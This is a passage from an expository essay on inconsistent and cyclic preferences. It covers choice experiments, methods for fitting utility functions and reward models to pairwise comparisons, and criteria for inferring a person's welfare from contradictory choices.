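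On average, 20.6% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 15.4% in the second violated weak stochastic transitivity. If noise caused these violations, each should have included at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted a choice between two lotteries as fast if the person's average time for it was below their median across all decisions. In the first experiment, 54% of the violations consisted only of fast choices, and in the second, 90% did. If about half the pairs counted as fast and speed were unrelated to the violations, only about one in eight three-step cycles would consist entirely of fast choices.

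They then applied the stricter test from the last section, in which one option must lead at every time limit. It revealed a preference for every pair in 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. For the median participant, 19.7% of these cycles were intransitive in the first experiment and 9.1% in the second. Individual participants' rates ranged from zero to 50%.

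One participant in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 65% of the time, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 90% of the time. But the same person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 60% of the time, and the response times supported all three preferences. This participant tended to choose the better chance when the lotteries were one step apart and the larger prize when they were two steps apart, the reverse of what Tversky's students did.

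Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard these results as conclusive evidence that some preferences are nontransitive. Someone who attributes the inconsistency to noise can reply that the theorem concerns long-run choice probabilities and response times, while participants made at most a few dozen choices per pair. For one pair, the participant in the scanner took one option 12 times out of 20. Someone who valued both options equally would take that option at least 12 times 25% of the time by chance.

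If someone picks between two lotteries by tossing a coin, at a speed that does not depend on the result, then in about 35% of sets of 20 choices, one lottery will have been chosen at least as often as the other at every time limit. The test will then report a preference that the person does not have. If, like the coffee drinker with a threshold, the person always picks A over C but tosses a coin for A and B and for B and C, the test will report a cycle in about 3% of such triples. In the scanner experiment, roughly 6% to 8% of all possible cycles were revealed. The comparison is only approximate, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimate response-time distributions instead of counting raw choices, and they include cycles of more than three lotteries. Chance could therefore explain some of the revealed cycles but probably not all of them.

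A related worry is that the test hardly changed the rate of cycles. In the first experiment, the average participant broke weak stochastic transitivity in about 21% of all possible cycles, and 19% of their fully revealed cycles were intransitive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take this as a sign that cycles are as common where the test gives no answer as where it gives one. But if noise caused many of the cycles, a test that filtered it out should have lowered the rate. Either the majority choices contained little noise, or the test did not remove it. One could tell which by simulating people with consistent preferences and realistic errors, and seeing how often the test reports cycles in experiments of the same size.

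A defender of mixtures can instead reply that the test may indicate a cyclic preference in someone who follows a consistent ranking every day. This would happen with the adviser who walks to the nearest meeting place if she answered equally quickly however near the places were. Someone who applies a simple rule, such as "take the larger prize today", may also answer at the same speed whatever the gap.

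Quick rules of thumb could also produce cycles without any noise. Choices took 1.5 seconds on average in the scanner and 2.0 seconds in the other experiment's sessions without a time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no more cycles in the second half of a session than in the first, and no effect of the time limit, so fatigue and hurry are unlikely causes. But a person who used the same rule throughout could produce cycles at the same rate in both halves, with or without a time limit. In the most frequent cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then undid them all in one large one. It remains open whether they would stand by those choices if they saw them side by side.

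### Ties, and prices that disagree with choices

All these experiments made people pick one gamble from every pair. Regenwetter and colleagues think that this can produce false cycles, and recommend letting people say that they are indifferent. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) offered 308 people in the UK and Germany the same menus of lotteries five times, without forcing them to choose. Repetition can reveal indifference, since someone who is indifferent between two lotteries may pick different ones on different occasions. About a quarter of the participants behaved throughout as if they were maximising a single utility function, and many people showed indifference between some of the lotteries. More people were consistent in their last 15 decisions than in their first 15, so some inconsistency disappears with practice, even when people aren't told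 how they are doing.

People also contradict themselves when they choose a safe gamble over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. Some regret theorists took this as a sign of cyclic preferences, while many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct them as they answer. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) asked whether noise could explain the contradiction instead.

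The usual test compares the share of people who choose the safe gamble with the share who put a higher value on it. These shares can differ even if everyone's preferences are stable. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer the safe gamble and choose it 95% of the time, while the other 40 slightly prefer the risky one but choose the safe one 40% of the time. Then 73% of choices are safe. If setting a price is harder than choosing, the first group might value the safe gamble more highly only 60% of the time, and the second group 45% of the time. The safe gamble would then get the higher value in only 54% of cases.

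O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of the two shares are compatible with stable preferences and checked 323 earlier experiments against them. Even under their strongest assumptions about noise, 55% of the experiments fell within the compatible range, and only 20% fell outside it by more than sampling error could explain. The test is lenient, however, because half of all conceivable results would count as compatible.

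A second collection of experiments had better data because the same people had both made choices and stated values. A test that assumed normal distributions for both tastes and errors rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The mismatches between choices and valuations had no overall direction. People were more cautious in their choices when one option was a certain amount and the other a lottery with two outcomes, but more cautious in their valuations when the lottery had three. So noise can account for much of what looked like a general tendency to be more cautious when choosing, but something besides noise affects answers to particular kinds of question. Alternatively, the errors may not follow a normal distribution, in which case preferences may be stable.

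### How common the inconsistencies are

Nearly everyone reverses some choices. The median student in Birnbaum's study gave a different answer to about one question in ten when asked it again within minutes, and the students had agreed to answer the same questions 60 times. Slower changes of preference are also common, since 14 of the 22 students showed them within two hours.

Persistent cyclic preferences are rarer. Roughly a sixth to a third of people show them when choosing between gambles designed to produce cycles. Most of these people show cycles only occasionally. Five of Birnbaum's seven students had them in about a third of cases or fewer. The rate is likely to be lower for ordinary options, but no experiment described here offered people a random sample of them.

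In the new experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, students made 20 rounds of choices between gambles. From the reported counts of cycles in each round, we can work out that about 11% of triples of gambles were cyclic in each of the two cash sets, compared with the 25% that coin tossing would give. When the prizes were coffees, sandwiches and film rentals, under 3% were cyclic, although the prizes a student liked better again came with smaller chances of winning. The students had clear preferences among these prizes and seem to have made most of their choices according to those preferences.

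Cyclic choices cost participants little money in these experiments, which may be part of the reason they occur. The best and worst of Tversky's five gambles differed by 37 cents in average payout, and in one of the later cash sets all the gambles had the same average payout. Using a quick rule makes sense when little depends on a choice and hundreds of similar choices remain.

The closest parallels outside the laboratory are series of options that trade one feature against another in small steps, such as phones with increasing storage and prices, or insurance policies with rising premiums and falling excesses. Tversky's results on choices between college applicants suggest that such cycles can also occur when the options don't involve money. Perceptual experiments by Tsetsos and colleagues produced them with options that differed only in the heights of bars.

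Choices of a job or a home differ more from these gambles. The options are usually few and far apart, which should make cycles less likely. But they also have many features that are hard to compare, which should make errors and conflicts more likely. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger, because they all depend on repeating the question, and nobody can choose a career 20 times under the same conditions. For such decisions, researchers usually have to infer a person's preferences from one answer to each of many different comparisons.

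## Fitting a utility function to inconsistent comparisons

A researcher who has one answer to each of many comparisons usually looks for the utility function that comes closest to reproducing those answers. The standard method assumes that choice probabilities follow the logistic curve and finds the utilities that make the observed answers most likely. If the person picked x over y, that answer adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))), which is small if x has a much higher utility than y and large if it has a much lower one. A computer adjusts the utilities to minimize the total penalty.

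This produces a utility function from any set of answers, however inconsistent, so getting one is no evidence that the person has one.

### What happens to a loop

The AI researcher Jan Kirchner tried the method on a toy problem. Kirchner trained a neural network on comparisons between pairs of options from an ordered list, and the network learned a utility for each option. When the comparisons were consistent, the network recovered the order, with roughly equal gaps in utility between neighbouring options. It still recovered the order when Kirchner made 10% of the choices random. When Kirchner made the choices run in a loop at one point in the list, the network still approximated the order reasonably well, but it gave the options around the loop nearly equal utilities.

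Suppose someone compares every pair of five options. She picks A over everything else and everything else over E, but she also picks B over C, C over D and D over B. B, C and D each beat E and one of the other two. Their positions are alike, so the best fit gives them the same utility.

More generally, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if every pair comes up equally often, the fit ranks the options by the average share of comparisons they win. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise changing its utility would improve the fit. Options with higher utility have more predicted wins, so ranking by utility gives the same order as ranking by actual wins. For consistent preferences, this is the same as ranking the options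 by how many others each one beats.

Kirchner hoped that the squeezed utilities would also show how close the options are in value, which would make it unnecessary to ask people about lotteries. This works if people make mistakes because two options are close in value. But someone who presses the wrong key in 5% of all choices will get equally spaced utilities for three options, even if she likes the first two almost equally and hates the third. If she makes no mistakes, the penalty keeps shrinking as the utilities move apart, so the size of the gaps depends on when training stops.

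### Two ways to repair a cycle

Suppose someone picks vanilla over chocolate, chocolate over mint and mint over vanilla. Hodge decomposition can fit a utility function to these choices if each preference has a number for its strength. It gives each flavour a utility score and splits the strengths into differences between scores and a remainder that runs in a circle. If all three preferences have a strength of 1, each flavour wins by 1 and loses by 1, so the scores are equal and the remainder contains the full strength of every preference.

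If the strengths differ, the scores can still rank some of the options. Suppose vanilla beats chocolate by 2, chocolate beats mint by 3 and mint beats vanilla by 1. When every pair has a number, an option's score is the sum of its wins minus the sum of its losses, divided by the number of options. Vanilla gets (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, chocolate gets (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3 and mint gets (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, so vanilla and chocolate tie above mint.

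| Preference | Strength | Difference in scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla over chocolate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chocolate over mint | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mint over vanilla | 1 | −1 | 2 |

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) explains that there is only one way to split the numbers like this. It also warns that fitting one score per option to wins and losses does not simply remove the circular part. The log odds of picking x over y, for example, are the logarithm of p(x,y)/p(y,x), which in the logistic model is the gap in utility when s = 1. If the strengths 2, 3 and 1 are log odds, they correspond to choice probabilities of 88%, 95% and 73%. Vanilla then wins 88% of the time against chocolate and 27% against mint, an average of 57%, while chocolate averages 54%. The logistic fit therefore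 puts vanilla slightly ahead of chocolate, although the decomposition makes them equal.

The other repair is to reverse as few of the person's choices as possible. With the three flavours, reversing any one choice is enough. Reversing mint over vanilla gives the ranking vanilla, chocolate, mint. Reversing vanilla over chocolate puts chocolate first, and reversing chocolate over mint puts mint first. Without further information, choosing between these rankings is arbitrary. If we know how strong each preference is, we can reverse the weakest, which here is mint over vanilla.

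Finding the fewest reversals is also hard when there are many options. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the blogger niplav, presents a program that tries every ranking and keeps those that need the fewest changes. Seven options have 5,040 rankings, and 15 have more than a trillion. Faster methods exist, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list. The program often found several equally good rankings, with an average of about 3.4 across all possible patterns of preference among four options, including incomplete ones. The average rose with the number of options.

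The better repair depends on what caused the cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except that she prefers 0 over 101. If the exception was a slip, reversing that one choice recovers her ranking exactly, while counting wins would tie 0 with 1 and 100 with 101. But if someone's cycle came from tossing a coin between flavours she could not tell apart, equal scores would be more accurate than any strict ranking.

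If the cycle is a real preference, both repairs misrepresent it. Equal scores predict that she will pick vanilla over chocolate half the time, but she always does. A strict ranking predicts two of the pairs correctly and always gets the third wrong. A researcher who only wants to predict her choices can keep the circular part of her preferences alongside the scores, as Okahara and colleagues do in their model.

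### Mistaking conflict for noise

A fit can also be misleading when there is no cycle. Suppose a person makes no errors but acts on one utility function 60% of the time and another 40% of the time.

| Utility function | How often she acts on it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4 |

She picks A over B 60% of the time. A researcher who assumes she has one utility function and makes errors will conclude that A is better by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and that she is wrong 40% of the time. But if a unit of utility is worth the same on both scales, B is better for her on average by 3.4 units. Someone who relied on the fit would then always give her the worse option.

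Asking her the same question more often would only confirm the 60%. She would make the same choices whether B were worth 0.1 or 1,000 on the second scale, so her choices between A and B don't show how much she wants B when she wants it.

The fit would do better if she made more errors. Suppose that, whichever utility function she is acting on, her choices follow the logistic curve with s = 1. When she acts on the first, the gap is only one unit, so she picks A 73% of the time. When she acts on the second, the gap is ten units, and she almost always picks B. Overall she picks A only 44% of the time, and the fit correctly ranks B first, because her errors show that her preference for A is weak. If s were below about 0.62, she would make too few errors, and the fit would rank A first again. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard way of combining different people's comparisons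 can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

The result also depends on which other options the researcher asks about. Suppose the person who makes no errors is also offered an option C, worth −1 on her first utility function and 5 on her second. She picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C every time. A now wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%, so the fit ranks B first even though she usually picks A over B. B happens to be better on average here. But if B were worth only 1 on her second utility function and C 0.5, she would make the same choices and the fit would still rank B first, although A would be better on average.

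### Reward models

AI developers fit utility functions to human comparisons on a large scale. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward model to their choices, usually with the logistic curve, and then trains the AI system to give responses that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this method also follows the Borda count when people's preferences differ, and that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

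Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. A system trained on the users' comparisons mentions the grants less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money. This example has the same structure as the 60/40 one, except that the two utility functions belong to different people instead of one person.

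*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no reward function matches the data, the fit still converges, given enough comparisons, to the logistic model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, with the most weight on the pairs that come up most often. In a test with 131,072 simulated comparisons, the fitted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data came from a logistic model and 6.6 points when they did not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the scores would have seen no sign that the model fit the data poorly.

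### The cycle test

In the logistic model, a single reward function can fit the comparisons exactly only if their odds multiply. If the odds of picking A over B are 2 to 1, and of B over C are 3 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that a reward function reproduces the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle.

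The snack choices reported by Si fail the cycle test by a wide margin, because participants picked KitKat over Fruit Snacks much less often than their other choices implied. The majority choices still form a consistent ranking, so data can fail the test without containing a majority cycle.

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, where people vote between responses from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per model was correct (p = 0.008). So one score per model probably cannot reproduce the votes exactly, but it comes close. The votes come from many people and prompts, which could produce a circular part even if each voter had consistent preferences.

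### Differences that people overlook

Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. Two responses may be hard to compare because they are about equally good, or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. In both cases the votes split almost evenly, so the logistic fit assigns the responses similar values. In Xing's model, the log odds are the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the comparison gets, plus any habitual leaning towards one side.

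If every comparison gets the same attention, the level of attention only changes the scale of the fitted utilities. If attention varies, the fitted utilities can rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose A is an accurate answer, B is a fluent answer with a subtle mistake and C is a poor answer, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C, but they miss most of what makes A good.

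| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The better answer wins a majority in every pair. But A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so the fit ranks B above A. An AI system trained on this reward model would learn to prefer B, which is fluent but wrong, to A.

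The same percentages could come from a person with conflicting utility functions who notices everything. She would rank the options A, B, C on 48% of occasions, A, C, B on 12% and B, C, A on 40%. If she cares much more about the choice on the occasions when she wants B, then B is the best option for her on average. The fit ranks B first both for her and for the inattentive voters, but this is correct only for her. No method of analysing these percentages alone could distinguish the two cases.

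Xing proves a general version of this. If we allow any amount of attention and any habitual leanings, every possible set of true values is compatible with every set of choice probabilities. Even without the leanings, any values that agree with the majority in each pair will fit. More votes do not remove this ambiguity. They help if we know how much attention people pay, but halving the attention means we need about four times as many votes to learn which of two responses is better. It may therefore be cheaper to give people more time or point out what they might miss than to collect more votes.

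### Finding hidden types

One way to handle differing preferences is to fit a separate utility function to each type of person, but one choice between two options from each person is not enough to find the types, even with infinitely many people. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a simple case. Suppose half of all users like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Every pair of answers then splits the users 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

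Chidambaram and colleagues' solution is to ask each person to choose among three options. Suppose the answers are one, two and three pages long, and each extra page raises an answer's utility by 2 for half the users and lowers it by 2 for the other half. With logistic errors, about 44% of users pick the shortest answer, 44% the longest and 12% the middle one. If nobody cared about length, a third of users would pick each answer. They show that such three-way choices are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences, provided that utility is a weighted sum of known features and the options vary enough.

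Another solution is to ask the same person twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three populations that each split 50–50 on a question.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees with herself | People who decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's answers are noisy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
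| Nobody has a preference, so all toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

These populations look the same in anonymous forced choices. Asking each person the same question twice identifies the second, and letting people decline to choose separates the first from the third. In mixed cases, the gap between the first two columns of percentages measures how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people. If two different people disagree 45% of the time and one person contradicts herself 15% of the time, that amount is 30 percentage points. Like Birnbaum's method of asking a question twice in one session, this measure is inaccurate if people remember their first answer or change their minds before giving the second.

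A third approach is to fit a mixture directly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) developed a method for doing this with language models' choices and also applied it to human data. They assume that each choice is based on one of up to five sets of utilities, picked at random with fixed probabilities. With some probability the choice is then a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the logistic curve for that set. The method favours fewer sets. In tests on simulated data, it recovered up to four sets well but did worse with five.

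The human data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. Chawla and colleagues used choices between single pedestrians of 50 kinds and found three sets of utilities. The first accounts for 59% of the choices and favors saving children and pregnant women. The second accounts for 26% and roughly reverses the first, favoring doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. The remaining 15% follow a third pattern that is neither similar to the first nor simply its reverse. A single fitted ranking would have blended the three sets and hidden the disagreement between the first two.

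These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), Zhao and Xia proved in 2019 that different mixtures of logistic models can produce the same choice probabilities. Chawla and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish several sets of utilities from errors that are correlated across options, and that they have no independent evidence that the sets are real. Their human data also pool many people's answers, so the 26% is a share of choices, not necessarily of participants.

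## Which preferences to treat as the person's own

A utility function that predicts someone's choices well may still be a poor guide to acting on her behalf. Suppose our diner is stuck in a meeting and a colleague offers to fetch her lunch. He knows her past orders, which are inconsistent. If he fits a ranking to them and buys whatever comes first, he is assuming that the ranking reflects what she wants, when it may only summarize her past orders.

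Inconsistency alone is not enough to determine which of a person's choices to trust. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the problem with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so it is hard to think of a good reason for the difference. But the data do not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

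Some choices are obviously mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer buys from the more expensive one, we can assume she would rather have paid less. Infante and colleagues point out that there is no such objective ranking of an apple and a Mars bar.

### Averaging out the errors

If the diner's orders vary only because of noise, it is reasonable to treat her average choice as her true preference, because her errors are misreadings she would correct if she could. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists aggregated choices among six approaches to finding the preferences that represent a person's real interests.

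But averaging removes only the errors that cancel out. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. A canteen that collected thousands of orders, all in the late afternoon, could get a very precise average that still differed from the one it would get after lunch.

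Someone therefore has to decide how much each occasion counts. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, start from the principle that if a person's choices on cloudy days and her choices on sunny days each support x over y, then all her choices together should too. With some further conditions, this principle leads to a scoring rule. To score an option, the rule multiplies how often she picks it in each situation by a weight for that choice in that situation, then adds up the results.

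Chambers and Hayashi give the example of choosing a present for a friend who picks x when offered x or y, but y when offered x, y or z. If all the weights are equal, x and y tie. You might give her x because it won the direct comparison, or y because it won against more alternatives. Her choices do not determine the weights, which depend on what Chambers and Hayashi call a "prior view". They regard the resulting ranking as a suitable proxy for her welfare, not as her true preference.

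### The transitive core

When a person notices only differences above a threshold, her choices are too coarse to show everything that might matter to her. Imagine the diner is looking for a flat and cares only about the commute, but does not notice differences of ten minutes or less. Four flats are 20, 26, 32 and 38 minutes from her office.

| Commute | She prefers it to | She is indifferent between it and |
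|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 32, 38 | 26 |
| 26 minutes | 38 | 20, 32 |
| 32 minutes | None | 26, 38 |
| 38 minutes | None | 32 |

*The transitive core* (Nishimura 2018) ranks two options by how each compares with every other option, as Scott and Suppes did for semiorders, but it also allows cyclic preferences. Option x ranks at least as high as y if the person does not strictly prefer y to x, and x does at least as well as y against every third option. An option does best against a third when the person strictly prefers it, next best when she is indifferent, and worst when she strictly prefers the third.

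The 20-minute flat ranks above the 26-minute one because she prefers it to the 32-minute flat, while she is indifferent between 26 and 32. The 26-minute flat ranks above the 32-minute one because it compares better with both the 20-minute and 38-minute flats. The 32-minute flat ranks above the 38-minute one because she prefers the 26-minute flat to the 38-minute one but not to the 32-minute one. The transitive core therefore ranks all four flats, although she is indifferent between each one and the next.

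Nishimura proves that this works for any semiorder if utility varies continuously across the options and spans more than twice the threshold. He treats the recovered order as the person's true preference, because she would choose according to it if she could perceive every difference.

This is convincing for commutes. Six minutes each way, five days a week, adds up to an hour a week, and the commuter would presumably want to know about it. It is less convincing for the coffee drinker. A difference in sugar that she cannot taste does not matter to her if she cares only about taste, but it might if she also cares about her teeth. Her choices could be the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to serve her interests has to find out why she prefers less sugar.

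### Cycles that the core leaves unranked

If someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the core ranks none of the three. It cannot rank A above B, because the person prefers B to C but does not prefer A to C. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs.

No rule that ignores the names of the options could do better here. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the pattern of preferences unchanged, so a rule that put A above B would also have to put B above C and C above A, which repeats the cycle.

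Leaving the options unranked is different from giving them equal utility, which is what the logistic fit does. If they had equal utility, a small improvement to C would make it the best of the three. But if the person still prefers B to the improved C, the core ranks the improved C above the original C and leaves it unranked against A and B.

A cycle need not make the whole ranking unusable. The person in the earlier example prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except that she prefers 0 over 101. Each of her preferences belongs to some cycle, so discarding every preference in a cycle would leave none. The core keeps the numbers from 1 to 100 in order and leaves only 0 and 101 unranked.

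Options can also be ranked by counting the comparisons each one wins, with a tie as half a win. This ranking agrees with the core wherever the core ranks two options. It also ranks the pairs that the core leaves unranked, so Nishimura describes the core as the more reliable part of the fuller ranking. A researcher who has fitted a utility function to someone's choices could use the core to check which parts of the function to rely on.

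The method assumes that the person has transitive preferences and that the cycles are mistakes. If Baumann is right that some cyclic preferences are rational, there may be no true order to recover. Even then, leaving a cycle unranked misrepresents the person less than imposing an order on it.

### Choosing the weights

When someone's choices are inconsistent because her standards conflict, she may have no overall ranking until somebody sets the weights. If health and cost each have a weight of 1, the diner's scores put pizza ahead of lentils when taste has a weight above 4/3, and lentils ahead when it has a lower one. A colleague who chooses the weight for taste is making a value judgement about how much health the diner should give up for a better-tasting lunch. Her past orders can at most show which weights she used, and she may have used different ones on different days.

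The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that there may be no uniquely correct weights. In her example, she chooses skimmed or full-fat milk for her coffee depending on the machine's default setting or whether something has just reminded her to live more healthily. Her desires for taste and health are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade them off, in which case neither choice need be a mistake. The person who stocks the office fridge cannot tell which milk serves her better, but if she always chooses either milk over cream, they can at least avoid buying only cream.

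### Counting only uncontradicted choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, turn this kind of caution into a formal criterion. They count x as better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options are and however the options are presented. They think choices deserve respect in themselves, whether or not those choices reveal an underlying aim, and unlike Nishimura, they do not try to recover a true preference.

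Suppose the diner picks pizza over salmon, salmon over lentils and lentils over pizza, and takes pizza when all three are on the menu. She never takes salmon when she could have pizza, or lentils when she could have salmon, so pizza is better than salmon and salmon is better than lentils. Pizza and lentils remain unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. The colleague can buy pizza, since neither of the other dishes is better.

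This result depends heavily on her choice from the full menu. If she had taken lentils, the criterion would rank lentils above pizza and pizza above salmon, and the colleague should buy lentils. If he had seen only her choices between pairs, the criterion would reproduce her cycle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion never produces a cycle if we know what she would choose from every finite set of options. They also prove that no other criterion that always respects her choices can rank more pairs.

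A criterion that respects every choice can give two answers to the same question. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever it is the only flavour or one of two, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. The criterion allows us to conclude either that she is best off with nothing, because she chose that from the thirty, or that she is best off with strawberry, because she chose it when the decision was less overwhelming.

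Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also discards a lot of information when choices are noisy. If someone picks A over B 99 times and B once, the single exception leaves A and B unranked. A person with Thurstone's normally distributed errors would eventually pick every option over every other, so the criterion would rank nothing. If the flat hunter ever took the 26-minute flat over the 20-minute one, the criterion would leave them unranked, while the core ranks them. The problem is smaller if she makes only small mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion approaches an ordinary ranking as a person's choices get closer to the best available option.

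Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow us to exclude choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If she chose x after hearing a description, but y after being given only part of it in writing in a dark room, we should go by her choice of x. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before crossing the road because they expect traffic from that side, so we should not infer from their decision to cross that they prefer the danger.

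The snack choices are harder to sort in this way. *Which choices merit deference* discusses the view that we should defer to choices people make after slow deliberation. If being about to eat makes someone impulsive, the apple she chose a week ahead is better for her by her own standards. But Bernheim and Rangel note that one could equally say people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right.

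### Authority over actual choices

Infante and colleagues object to any attempt to find a person's true preferences by removing mistakes from their choices. They argue that such attempts treat the person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain why hunger draws attention to Mars bars, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would choose between a Mars bar and an apple.

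*The econ within or the econ above* replies that the project needs no inner agent and can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This avoids the odd psychology of an inner agent but does not identify the right snack, because her preferences would fit together whether she always chose apples or always chose Mars bars.

Thoma describes a dilemma for anyone who appeals to true preferences. If a person's true preferences are her actual better judgement, she acts against her own judgement whenever she departs from them, which is hard to believe of a choice of milk. If they are the preferences she would have if she were ideally rational, it is unclear why they should count as hers, or why they should override what she wants now.

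This is a reason to treat a recovered ranking as evidence about what a person wants, not as an authority over her. If the colleague finds the diner already in the queue with a plate of lentils, he should not swap it for pizza just because his model ranks pizza first. He would need a specific reason, such as knowing that the lentils contain something she is allergic to. When she is absent, he has to rely on some ranking, and the cautious methods have an advantage. A fitted utility function can rank x above y even if she strictly prefers y when offered the two, but the transitive core never does.

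Even a cautious approach requires value judgements. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to infer what is good for people from inconsistent choices, and ask theorists to state the values they rely on. They warn that a theorist who defines someone's welfare in advance may violate normative individualism, the principle that a person's welfare should depend on their own values.

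### Preferences about preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong would use people's own views about their preferences to guide the repair of inconsistent ones. Consistency alone cannot guide it, because we can often redescribe an inconsistent preference as a consistent one. For example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose seems likely to waste money on taxis. But if she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends her weekends in San Jose, she wants to travel in a circle.

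Armstrong also considers someone who wants a certain amount of company each week. We could call this an error, on the grounds that she either likes company or does not. We could accept it as a preference in its own right, or treat it as a means to something deeper, such as feeling connected to people. If we call too many preferences errors, she will have none left. If we accept them all, every passing mood will count as one of her values. If we reduce them all to something deeper, we may give her a drug that makes her feel connected instead of helping her find friends.

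Armstrong would decide between these readings by looking at her meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences. Her favourite film may depend on her mood. If she likes having changing moods, her changing preferences need no correction. If she would like to be rid of her worst moods, what she wants in those moods should count for less. On this approach, consistency is itself a preference that people hold to some degree, and a person might want it in her spending but not in her taste in films.

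Armstrong proposes that an AI system collect the preferences and meta-preferences a person has in reasonable situations, excluding, for example, those she would form only under the influence of drugs. The system would weight most preferences by their strength and add them up, giving more weight to those she endorses and less to those she disowns. For preferences about the kind of person she wants to be, Armstrong favours a method closer to judging an option by its lowest score on any of them, so that none is neglected. Strong enough meta-preferences could change the method itself.

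Suppose the diner gives taste a weight of three and health and cost a weight of one each, and she wishes she cared less about taste. If this wish halves the weight on taste, pizza still beats lentils by 21.5 to 20.5. If it cuts the weight to one, lentils win by 19 to 17. The result depends on how much influence the wish should have. Armstrong accepts that such settings are somewhat arbitrary, since he aims for a summary of the diner's preferences that is adequate rather than perfect.

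One objection is that people may endorse an inconsistency after thinking about it. The student in Tversky's experiment who called his rule reasonable did not defend the cycles it produced, but someone else might know about the cycles and keep the rule anyway. Armstrong's method is meant to end in a single utility function, partly because events may otherwise push a person towards consistency in ways she would not have chosen. Someone who keeps the rule could answer that she would rather turn down the occasional bad trade than change what she wants. If her meta-preferences are to guide the repair, it should leave her cycle in place.

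Meta-preferences can also be worse than the preferences they are about. Someone may disown a harmless pleasure because she has read bad advice about it. Armstrong would give more weight to the preferences themselves in such cases, but someone else must then judge which of the person's meta-preferences are mistaken. Armstrong also concedes that people may object to any summary of their preferences that an AI system shows them.

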